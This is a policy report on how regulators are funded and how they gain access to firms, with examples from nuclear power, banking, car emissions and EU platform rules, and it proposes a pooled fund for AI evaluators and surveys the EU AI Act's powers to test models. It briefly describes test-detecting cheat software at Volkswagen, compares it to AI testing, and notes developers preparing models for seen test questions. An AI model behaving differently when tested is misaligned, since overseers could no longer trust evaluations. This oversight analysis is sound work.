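| European Commission, for large platforms | Digital Services Act (2022) | The platforms and search engines | The Commission, from an estimate of its costs |

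### Nuclear power: fees from licensees, a budget from Congress

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors and other users of nuclear material. The 2019 Act requires it to recover about 100% of its annual budget, less certain excluded amounts, through fees (NRC, *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026). The budget request for fiscal year 2026 was $971.5 million, and the exclusions came to just over $152 million (Nuclear News, *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal*, 2026). That left applicants and licensees to pay about $819.4 million, or 84% of the request.

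The NRC bills nuclear companies by the hour for licensing and inspection work. The standard rate for 2026 is $337, and applicants with advanced reactor designs pay $154 for some activities, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. Annual fees make up the rest. If one company needs fewer hours of review, other licensees pay more in annual fees and the NRC collects the same total. The 2019 Act is also meant to limit these increases by holding the annual fee for an operating reactor to its 2015 level plus inflation. If many reactors closed, Congress would have to make up the difference or accept a smaller regulator.

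The NRC can spend only what Congress appropriates, so fee income does not give it more to spend. In March 2026, the agency had to base its proposed 2026 fees on its own budget request because Congress had not yet passed a full-year appropriation.

The arrangement shields the NRC from any single reactor operator, but not from the White House. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the agency to rewrite its rules and decide applications faster. The next month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. The order also required fixed caps on what the NRC charges for its services. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) told Congress that the caps would make costs more predictable and its own work more efficient. The caps could also discourage reviewers from asking further questions as a review nears its limit. The agency has little financial reason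 to avoid an overrun, because annual fees make up the shortfall, but an overrun would be embarrassing when it is under orders to work faster.

By September 2026 the rewrite covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to the NRC's chairman published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). One proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a long-standing principle of radiation protection, with fixed thresholds. The letter supported efficient regulation but questioned whether the NRC had weighed the combined effect of so many changes on safety and independent oversight. It also asked how much of the cost the agency was recovering through fees, and how that affected medical licensees' bills. Hospitals may therefore be helping to pay for a rewrite that neither they nor the NRC chose.

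The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the agency's autonomy with the phrase "Independence does not mean isolation". He also said that regulators had to license reactors more quickly because demand for power was soaring (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Faster licensing need not be less safe, and a president is entitled to a nuclear policy. But the industry's fees do not determine whether the NRC would refuse an instruction it thought dangerous.

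### Auditing: a fee on the clients

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it in 2002 after auditors failed to stop frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Its main income is an "accounting support fee", which the board divides among listed companies in proportion to their market value. Broker-dealers have also paid since 2010. Kalkar and colleagues note that a company that does not pay faces legal action.

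The PCAOB's funding is further removed from the firms it oversees than an ordinary levy would be, because most of the money comes from the audit firms' clients. A large accounting firm that resents an inspection report has almost no fee to withhold. The clients are also numerous, so the PCAOB is about as far as an overseer can get from relying on three or four payers.

The weak point of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is its dependence on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves its budget and the fee that funds it, and appoints its board. The president chooses the SEC's members. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The plan failed in June, when the Senate's parliamentarian found that it broke the rules for budget bills. A month later the PCAOB's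 chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC then approved a 2026 budget of about $362 million, about 9% less than the year before.

The PCAOB would have shrunk even if companies had paid everything they owed. Its smaller budget does not prove that its inspections are weaker, and some of the saving came from cutting board members' high salaries.

### Consumer finance: money from the central bank

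The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises banks and other lenders on behalf of their customers. In 2010, Congress designed the bureau's funding so that it would not depend on lenders or annual appropriations. The Federal Reserve must transfer the amount the director requests as "reasonably necessary" for the bureau's work, up to a cap. The cap was originally 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Lenders' trade groups argued that this funding arrangement was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in 2024.

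The protection turned out to depend on having a director who wanted the money. In February 2025 Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, became the bureau's acting director and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In July Congress lowered the cap from 12% to 6.5%. At the new percentage, the cap for fiscal year 2025 would have been about $446 million instead of about $823 million. In November the Justice Department advised that the bureau could not lawfully draw any money, because the Act refers to the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings" and the Federal Reserve had been making losses. A federal judge rejected that reading in December, and Vought requested money again in January 2026.

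Critics of the bureau reasonably argue that elected legislators supervise an agency mainly by controlling its spending, so an agency that sets its own budget is less accountable to voters. That argument supports having Congress vote on the bureau's money, but it doesn't support letting an acting director decline it. If Congress had required the Federal Reserve to pay the bureau a fixed sum automatically every quarter, Vought could not have stopped the money by failing to ask for it, although he could still have left it unspent.

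### Large platforms: the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts special duties on online platforms and search engines that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month. These companies must pay the European Commission an annual supervisory fee, assess and reduce the risks their services create, undergo independent audits and give researchers data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

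The European Commission estimates what supervision will cost the following year and divides the sum among the services it supervises, mainly by their number of users in the EU. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) caps each company's levy at 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. The Commission divides any amount above the cap among the companies still below it, and repeats the calculation until it has allocated the full cost.

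The cap makes the fee depend heavily on profit. A company with a €60 billion profit could owe up to €30 million, more than half of the €54.8 million the Commission charged all companies in 2025. An unprofitable rival with as many users would owe nothing. This may soon matter for AI. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties will apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. If OpenAI reports a loss for the year that determines its fee, other companies will pay for the supervision of ChatGPT.

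#### The Meta and TikTok rulings

To divide the bill, the Commission has to know how many users each service has, and the companies know this best. For the first fee, in 2023, it decided not to rely on their figures, because the companies had counted users in different ways and some had claimed confidentiality. It instead used estimates based on data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. Meta and TikTok sued the Commission.

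In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the figures the companies reported, and asked for more information if it doubted them. The General Court disagreed, holding that the Commission had good reason to apply one method to everyone because the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others. But the court annulled the Commission's individual billing decisions on 10 September 2025 because the Commission had attached the method to them, when the law required a delegated act, a kind of rule that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block.

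Meta and TikTok won on procedure but still had to pay the fee. The court found no error in their obligation to pay, and it kept the annulled decisions in force while the Commission corrected its method, for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission did not have to return the 2023 fees for the time being, The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025) reported. Both cases were under appeal in March 2026, so the 12 months had not begun.

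The ruling's substance is good for overseers. If each company's bill had been based on its own count, a company could have cut its share of the levy by undercounting, and overseers would again have depended on companies for access to information.

More lawsuits followed. Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and the pornography site Stripchat have challenged the use of group-wide profits and the user counts, among other things, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists eleven pending cases and records that every company paid its 2025 fee by the deadline. These companies kept funding their supervisor while suing it, whereas a developer in a dispute with METR or Accenture could stop cooperating.

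#### Who can lean on the Commission?

No separate legislature or agency sets the total for the Commission each year, as one does for the NRC and the PCAOB. But the Commission is a political institution, and it negotiates the EU's trade deals. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies. In December, weeks after the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, on X, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country.

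No evidence has emerged that this pressure reduced the fee. It rose from €45 million for 2024 to €58 million for 2025, according to *Largest online platforms charged EUR58 million for EU digital rules supervision* (Bertuzzi, 2025), before falling slightly to €54.8 million for 2026. The Commission has been more hesitant about charging for its other big technology law, the Digital Markets Act, which aims to curb the power of the largest platforms. In July 2025 it said it had no plans for such a fee, despite calls from Germany and some members of the European Parliament, according to Profit's *EU drops plan to levy oversight fees on big tech* (2025). A few days later the EU agreed a tariff deal with the United States, where most of the companies the law covers are based. The timing suggests a link between the two decisions but doesn't prove one. Taxpayers continue to cover the cost of supervision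 under the law.

### The opposite failure: too little money

An overseer that no firm can influence may still lack the money for inspections. The standard example is the US Minerals Management Service, which leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's royalties and regulated the safety of offshore drilling. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and spilling nearly five million barrels of oil.

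In January 2011, President Obama's commission on the spill criticised the arrangement that required one agency to both raise revenue from drilling and restrain it, and found that raising revenue had taken priority. The agency collected billions of dollars a year from the industry, but that money went to the Treasury and other public funds, while safety work relied mostly on modest appropriations. In the Gulf, the agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 offshore facilities.

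The pressure on the agency came from a government that wanted the royalty income. This was not the usual kind of funding dependence, because no oil company could have cut the agency's budget by withholding royalties. The Interior Department broke up the agency and separated revenue collection from safety regulation, which the commission thought necessary but insufficient. The commission also wanted drilling companies to pay regular fees for their own regulation, so that safety no longer had to compete for scarce public money.

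The commission's public inquiry recommended industry funding, which critics of the FDA object to. The two positions are compatible because the commission wanted Congress to impose the fees by law, whereas drug companies negotiate theirs and get commitments in return.

#### What regulators report

In 2021 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asked economic regulators how they were funded. These regulators oversee energy, telecommunications, transport and water, and are mainly concerned with prices and competition rather than safety. Of the 57 in the OECD's *Financial resources*, half relied on fees alone, 28% on the national budget alone and 22% on a mixture. The British, Irish and Italian regulators in the survey charge fees, while the French, German and Spanish ones draw on the national budget, according to *Source of funding of regulators, by sector and country*.

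Regulators with mixed funding were considerably more likely than the other two groups to report shortfalls, with 41% saying they had lacked enough money for all their duties at some point in the previous five years. This correlation does not show that mixed funding causes shortfalls, although it could do so if each payer expects the other to fill the gap. The mixed group contained only about a dozen regulators, and agencies already short of money may have turned to a second source because the first was inadequate. Sector could matter too, since 35% of transport regulators reported shortfalls, compared with 8% of energy regulators, and the OECD sent out its questions in January 2021, when the pandemic had sharply reduced rail and air travel. The results also rely on regulators' own opinions of whether they needed more money, which are not impartial.

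Nine in ten regulators in the survey had their budgets decided annually. The OECD calls the budget decision a "pinch-point" for undue influence, and thinks yearly decisions make a regulator easier to influence than decisions covering several years. For about one in three, other government bodies could restrict spending after approving the budget, without asking the legislature. Fees did not fully protect regulators' funding, because at 38% of fee-funded regulators some of the fee revenue could go to other purposes, usually the central government's budget. In some of those cases, firms may pay the full cost of oversight without receiving it.

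A reserve helps a regulator cover its costs in a bad year, and a cap limits how much it can accumulate. Latvia's utilities regulator keeps its surplus fees, but once the reserve passes 25% of fee revenue, it returns the excess to companies through lower bills.

An overseer with enough money can still be short of staff. The European Commission spent €42.6 million on fee-funded supervision of platforms in 2025, almost €16 million less than planned, partly because new staff arrived later than expected. It will count the surplus towards its 2027 costs. The NRC can pass most of its costs to licensees and expects many more applications for advanced reactors, but GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that the agency needed to get better at assessing what staff it will require.

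### A pooled fund for AI evaluators

Several American states have begun to recognise independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. If developers choose and pay them, IVOs will have the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat had before the experiment there. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund instead and work out how it would collect, allocate and pay out money.

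They take ideas from five existing arrangements, of which the PCAOB's fee is the closest to what they want. The others each leave somebody with too much discretion, or fit only part of the job:

- **Britain's Financial Conduct Authority** can order a review of a financial firm by an outside "skilled person". The firm pays, and sometimes appoints the reviewer as well.
- **Meta's Oversight Board**, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, gets its money from an irrevocable trust. Meta put in $130 million for the first six years. It cannot take that back, but it can decline to add more.
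- **The International Accord** on safety in clothing factories charges brands on a sliding scale, but only brands that choose to sign.
- **The Health Effects Institute** studies air pollution with money from the US government and the motor industry. Separate committees review the research, so that the funders do not.

#### Collecting the money

A law would require companies to pay in advance. Each company's fee would depend on how much work its systems would take to evaluate, based on how complex they were and how much they had changed. A simple levy charges by size alone, so a large company with a harmless product can end up paying for a small one with a dangerous product. Charging for the work avoids this, but companies would argue about how much evaluation they needed, and one that simplified its paperwork might save money without making anything safer.

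A fund administrator would hold the money. It would sit under the body that designates IVOs but have its own governance, with no seats for developers or evaluators. Another public body would approve its budget and fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, and outside accountants would audit it every year.

Kalkar and colleagues also cite the FDA's user fees as a model, because drug companies pay the fees but the FDA makes the decisions. But bargaining over those fees gives drug companies the sort of influence the proposed fund should prevent.

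#### Allocating it

The administrator would divide the money into five accounts. The first would pay for evaluations, the largest task. The second would be a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, retesting systems and responding to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The other three would pay for shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration.

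The reserve is the best idea in the plan because, like the backchecks in Gujarat, it would allow a second opinion that the first evaluator could not control, for example on evidence that a developer had redacted.

To get an assignment, an IVO would submit an evaluation plan. A committee would judge whether each bidder had the skill and security to do the work before comparing prices. If several qualified, it could rotate the work among them. A developer could not choose its evaluator, but it could object to one with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications.

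#### Paying the evaluators

IVOs would receive their fees in stages, such as after gathering data and after delivering the final report. The administrator would accept work from competent evaluators who had followed their approved plan or justified any changes. Nobody would earn more for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

This removes the reward for leniency but does not directly reward accuracy. The Gujarat scheme paid auditors for accuracy, which could be checked by taking a second reading from the same chimney. AI evaluation does not yet have an equivalent check, so paying for accuracy would be premature for many tests. Under the proposal, periodic quality reviews would give IVOs some incentive to be accurate, because an IVO with poor reviews could lose future assignments or its designation.

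#### Could it survive with so few developers?

The fund would depend on a few companies from the start. If it needed $71 million a year, the amount METR raised in six months, and four developers paid equal shares, each would owe about $18 million. If one left, the other three would owe about $24 million each. Companies that spend billions on computing could afford either sum, but all four would have an interest in a smaller fund and well-staffed lobbying offices to push for one. Kalkar and colleagues expect companies that use AI in their own businesses to contribute as the market grows, which would spread the cost and reduce the developers' influence.

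Protecting the fund from politicians would be harder. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the designating body might need to be insulated from political shifts, and that it doesn't have to be part of the government. But the House voted to abolish the PCAOB even though it is legally a private nonprofit corporation.

For now, the fund has no legal basis. California's 2026 law lets the state designate IVOs but does not require developers to use them, so a developer that dislikes the price or the evaluator can choose not to hire one.

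## Legal rights of entry and inspection in nuclear power, banking and cars

An overseer with a secure budget still needs access to the firm. American law gives nuclear inspectors and bank examiners that access without the firm's permission. The inspectors have an office in every nuclear power plant, and the examiners can question bankers under oath. Independent car testers have no such powers, but they can rent a car and measure its exhaust on the road without asking the maker. Car testers uncovered Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions, but nuclear inspectors did not uncover the corrosion of a reactor in Ohio, and bank examiners did not uncover a $6.2 billion trading loss at JPMorgan.

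| | Nuclear inspectors | Bank examiners | Independent car testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can they see? | The plant, its records and its staff at work | All the bank's affairs | Whatever they can measure on the car |
| How soon? | Immediately | As often as the supervisor thinks necessary | Once the car is on sale |
| What if the firm refuses? | Fines or, in serious cases, a shutdown | Fines, prosecution or, in some cases, loss of the charter | The maker has nothing to refuse |

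### Inspectors who work at the plant

In the early 1970s, American nuclear inspectors travelled to power plants from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). They therefore had to trust the operators' records, as staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pointed out when they proposed a change. A 1974 trial stationed two inspectors near the plants they covered. The NRC assigned the first 20 resident inspectors in 1978, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 it hurried to place them at every operating site, finishing by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

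A federal regulation, 10 C.F.R. 50.70, requires the operator of a nuclear plant to give federal inspectors a private, rent-free office with full access to the plant, and to provide heating and cleaning for it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). Once inspectors have shown identification and passed the usual security and radiation checks, they must get "immediate unfettered access" equal to that of regular employees (FindLaw). The operator may not warn its staff that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks it to.

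An operator that turned an inspector away would break the rules it must follow to keep its licence. The NRC can fine the operator, and can shut a plant that breaches its licence and poses an undue risk.

Each nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees about safety concerns. Charnock and colleagues cite the regulation as a precedent for embedded AI assessors.

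People who work in the same building for years tend to make friends, and the NRC (1997) wrote that keeping inspectors objective had been a main concern since the programme began. The NRC discourages inspectors from attending social events with plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationships. No inspector can stay at one plant for more than seven years, according to the NRC, but inspectors can spend a whole career in the job by moving between plants.

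The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires inspectors to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, and managers to assess the inspectors' objectivity annually. It defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism. Senior managers are also supposed to ask operators for feedback on how the NRC does its work. This feedback may expose inspectors who bully people, but it also lets companies complain about inspectors who are merely strict.

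### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 FirstEnergy, the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, found a pineapple-sized hole in the steel cap of its reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel over several years. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the coolant in, and it had begun to bulge. If the lining had burst and the back-up systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

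Resident inspectors were at the plant throughout, and they had seen plenty of signs:

- **Leaks:** in 1999 FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve, but the reactor still lost 0.15 to 0.25 gallons of coolant a minute to unexplained leaks, against about 0.06 a few years earlier. The NRC's limit was one gallon, so it did not pursue the difference.
- **Clogged filters:** the plant's radiation monitors normally needed new filters once a month. Between 1998 and 2002, boric acid put the monitors out of action hundreds of times.
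- **Dirty air coolers:** these had seldom needed cleaning. FirstEnergy cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
- **Rust:** the filters also collected particles of iron oxide, which corroding steel produces. NRC reports called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel".

A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the cap in 2000. The inspector did not remember them, but told GAO he would not have thought them important at the time. The regional inspector who oversaw that year's check of the cap had not heard of the NRC's warnings about boric acid, although the agency sent out only about six such bulletins and letters a year.

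The inspectors therefore had the access they needed but did not understand what they saw. They also had false information, because FirstEnergy's work orders and later reports recorded that it had cleaned the cap before restarting the reactor in 2000, when it had not finished. One inspector said he had assumed the company would take care of it. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that FirstEnergy had also failed to report earlier signs of corrosion, and that by 1998 the acid crystals were thick enough to hide the metal.

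The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. With less scrutiny, it was less able to tell whether the company had no problems or was concealing them, which made its misjudgment hard to correct.

#### The argument over shutting down

In August 2001, after another plant had found cracked tubes, the NRC told the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their own tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until 31 March, when it planned to stop for refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then compromised and let it run until 16 February.

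The NRC's inspector general concluded that officials had "strong justification" for an earlier shutdown, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* (2002). ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant* reported that the officials had allowed the delay largely because they worried about the cost to FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for the whole Commission in *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse* that one of the five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

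GAO did not determine what had motivated the staff, but it found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut a plant and took more than a year to give its reasons. The NRC also relied on a risk estimate that was too low, and even that estimate was above the level it normally accepted. Even if the staff were worried about the company's costs, fear of losing licence fees is an unlikely explanation, because the NRC can recover one plant's share from the others.

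The NRC later estimated that the cap would have lasted 2 to 13 months after 16 February. By the shortest estimate, it would have failed in mid-April, about two weeks after the date FirstEnergy first asked for. The NRC did not know about the hole when it bargained for an earlier date, so the extra margin was partly luck.

### Bank examiners and the London Whale

Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs" of any national bank, as often as the agency thinks necessary. They can question its officers and agents under oath. If a bank does not act on the OCC's recommendations within 120 days, the OCC can publish its report on the bank after 90 days' notice. These powers come from 12 U.S.C. 481, *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*.

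The same section sets penalties for refusing an examination, but only for refusals by a bank's affiliates, the other companies in its group. If an affiliate shuts out an examiner, the bank can be fined up to $5,000 a day or lose its charter. The fine is trivial for a large bank, and losing the charter is so severe a penalty that the OCC could hardly impose it on one. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years under the U.S. Code's *Obstructing examination of financial institution* (2023). Regulators can also bring civil cases and impose their own sanctions, according to K&L Gates' *Obstructing Bank Examinations Is a Costly Crime* (2018).

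A bank can avoid all of this by answering the examiners' questions and leaving things out.

#### What JPMorgan stopped sending

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It put some of the money into credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay. In the first three months of 2012, the office's London traders increased the face value of these contracts from $51 billion to $157 billion. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion on them.

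The OCC had about 65 examiners stationed at JPMorgan. In 2013 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the bank had not told the OCC how large and risky the portfolio had become, and had left separate figures for the portfolio out of its routine reports. Some monthly reports on the performance of the bank's investment office stopped arriving in early 2012, and the OCC did not notice at the time.

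JPMorgan had earlier stopped sending the OCC daily profit-and-loss figures for its investment bank. An OCC official told the subcommittee that the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had ordered this because he thought the OCC was getting too much information. The bank later resumed the reports.

Missing data excuses only some of what the OCC overlooked. The investment office exceeded its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and reports the OCC received showed breaches. They also showed that a new model had roughly halved the office's measured risk in late January. The examiners should have asked whether the risk itself had fallen or only the measurement, but they did not.

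On 6 April, news organisations reported that a JPMorgan trader in London, nicknamed the London Whale, had taken positions big enough to move the market. The OCC asked the bank to explain. JPMorgan replied with reassurances and aggregate figures, and the examiners considered the matter closed. On 10 May the bank announced that it had lost $2 billion.

In 2010, the OCC had examined the investment office and told the bank to document its investment decisions better. Ina Drew, who ran the office, objected that senior executives already knew what the office was doing and that it had little need for more limits, controls or reports. The OCC did not make sure the bank complied.

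The OCC may have been more tolerant of JPMorgan because the agency's funding comes from fees paid by nationally chartered banks, and JPMorgan had once switched to a state charter. The case cannot show whether fees had this effect, because an overworked examiner who trusted a successful bank might have missed the same reports.

### Measuring the exhaust without asking Volkswagen

Before 2015, regulators mostly measured a new car's emissions in a laboratory, by running the car on rollers through a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised this pattern, turned the pollution controls fully on during the test, and turned them down on the road.

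In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University, hoping to show that diesel cars sold in America were cleaner than those in Europe. It did not suspect fraud. The engineers tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, renting two of the cars and borrowing the third from its owner. They put portable measuring equipment in the back of the cars and drove them around California, taking the Passat as far as Seattle.

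The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so neither diesel engines in general nor faulty equipment could easily explain the result. Both Volkswagens had passed when the team tested them in the California regulator's laboratory.

In May 2014 the engineers published results showing that the cars behaved differently on the road. They could not show why, much as a tester with black-box access to an AI model can observe a failure without finding its cause. California's Air Resources Board and the US Environmental Protection Agency investigated. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled about half a million cars for a software update, but when California tested the updated cars in 2015, they still emitted too much. The two agencies then refused to certify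 Volkswagen's next diesel models until the company explained the discrepancy. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, 16 months after the engineers published their results.

An outside test of a few cars found what official testing had missed, but it took two regulators with the power to block sales to get an explanation from Volkswagen. Outsiders can't rent a product for testing until it is on sale, and Volkswagen had been selling these cars in America since 2008.

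#### Europe's 2018 reform

Most of the roughly 11 million cars with the software were outside the United States, many of them in Europe. A European carmaker could choose which national authority approved a model, much as an American bank chooses its charter, and could then sell the model throughout the European Union. The carmaker also chose and paid the firm that ran the tests. After approving a model, authorities rarely checked the cars on sale.

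The EU rewrote its vehicle approval law in 2018, and the new rules took effect in September 2020. Every EU country must now test at least one vehicle already on the market for every 40,000 newly registered there the year before, and never fewer than five. In countries that run more than five tests, at least a fifth must cover emissions. The European Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per faulty vehicle. Carmakers must also publish the data that independent testers need to check their vehicles.

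A country that registers 2.8 million vehicles a year has to test a minimum of only 70, including 14 for emissions. Testing 14 well-chosen cars could still reveal a fraud as widespread as Volkswagen's, which affected millions of vehicles with the same engines, but would be much less likely to reveal a fault in one slow-selling model.

The reform did less to change how testing firms are paid. In 2016 the Commission proposed cutting the direct financial link between carmakers and testing firms, but the final law relies more on auditing the firms, and carmakers still hire and pay them. The researchers in Gujarat, by contrast, changed how auditors were chosen and paid.

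The Commission is using its new power to test cars on the market. Its Joint Research Centre measures their emissions and has published results from its 2020 and 2021 programme. The programme shows that the Commission is testing, but it is weaker evidence that the testing works, since a run of clean results could mean that carmakers have stopped cheating or that the tests are too few or too predictable to catch them.

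### What a right of access needs in order to work

#### Knowing what to ask for

The engineers in West Virginia measured how much pollution came out of the car, so they did not have to rely on Volkswagen's account of its own product. The NRC's inspectors had a harder task at Davis-Besse, because no single reading broke a limit. The warning signs appeared over time, as filters clogged more often and the leak rate stayed above its old level.

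The NRC tells managers to ensure that inspectors do not "track or trend" minor issues, and it revised its manual in 2005, three years after Davis-Besse, to emphasise the point. It presumably wants inspectors to spend their time on serious matters. But if nobody at the NRC tracks minor issues, it has to rely on the operator to notice when they point to a serious problem, which FirstEnergy did not do at Davis-Besse. Disclosure duties like those Congress imposed on aircraft makers in 2020 help only if the firm recognises a danger and admits it.

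#### Staff to read it

JPMorgan's examiners had reports of broken limits but did not follow them up, so the number of people on site is a poor measure of oversight. At Davis-Besse, the NRC was short of staff. Its regional office had no senior engineer assigned to the plant for most of the year to June 1998, or from September 1999 to May 2000. The post was vacant during two of the shutdowns when inspectors could have examined the cap. GAO was not certain that filling the vacancies would have changed the outcome, because the inspectors on site did not understand the signs.

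The NRC still rations its inspectors' time. Under its *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), in force since July, managers who want to add an inspection should typically cut another. Unless headquarters issues a separate instruction, the programme does not require inspectors to check that an operator has done what a safety bulletin called for. A similar check in 2000 could have revealed that FirstEnergy had not cleaned the cap.

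#### Penalties for omission

A firm has a financial reason to admit a problem only if it expects hiding it to cost more. FirstEnergy spent about $23 million on replacement power during an ordinary 42-day shutdown in 2000, or roughly $550,000 a day. At that rate, a hypothetical three-week extra shutdown for the inspection would have cost about $11.5 million in replacement power. The NRC later fined the company $5.45 million, and in 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the agency. With penalties of about $33 million, a manager who thought the chance of exposure was below one in three would have expected to save money by keeping quiet.

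FirstEnergy also spent about $640 million over two years on repairs, other work and replacement power, nearly twenty times the penalties. The company had a strong financial reason to find the corrosion early but did not, so fines alone are not enough when managers do not believe anything is wrong.

Britain's financial regulator fined JPMorgan £137.6 million in 2013, partly because managers in London had deliberately misled it about the state of the trades.

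#### Willingness to act

European officials had evidence of excessive diesel emissions before the Americans did. The Joint Research Centre tested diesel cars on the road with portable equipment and reported in 2011 that their nitrogen oxide emissions were far over the limit. EU law already banned software that switches off pollution controls, but the Commission responded by working on a better test for future models. A European Parliament inquiry found in 2017 that no national authority had searched for the banned software before the American case became public. California had similar evidence in 2014 and threatened Volkswagen's sales.

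Part of the trouble was that the country that had approved a car was responsible for punishing its maker. After Volkswagen's confession, German officials tested Fiat Chrysler diesels and suspected they too had illegal software. Italy, which had approved the cars, disagreed, and in 2017 the European Commission opened legal proceedings against Italy for failing to act. Since 2020 the Commission has been able to test a suspect car and order a recall itself.

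## Legal rights of access to AI models

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to order a developer to open an AI model for testing, including its weights, and to fine one that refuses. It already had a similar power to test suspect cars without asking their makers. No American law goes as far. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028 but lets each developer hire its own auditor. California designates evaluators but does not require anyone to use them.

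### What the EU AI Act compels

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. A developer must tell the Commission when it knows it is building one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, spent the first year in technical discussions with developers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office still prefers discussion and reserves its formal powers for cases where that is not enough.

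#### Article 91: requests for information

The Commission can demand the documents the Act requires a developer to write, and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Each request must include its purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for a developer, but the developer remains responsible for anything they leave out, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

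Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the Office's power to request information from developers the foundation of the AI Act's enforcement. But these requests produce only the developer's own account of its model. The FAA's trouble with MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, began with relying on Boeing's account of the system.

#### Article 92: evaluations

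The AI Office can also test a model, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to check whether a developer is obeying the Act if the developer's written answers were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a systemic risk investigation, but the AI Office does not have to wait for one, so it avoids the circular rule that kept the FDIC out of Washington Mutual.

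The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights, source code and host computers, and for the ability to change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission may also ask to see everything that the developer's employees can see. It can set a minimum connection speed, so that a developer can't comply by providing access too slow to use.

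The Commission may make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do. A developer that saw the test questions could prepare its next model for them.

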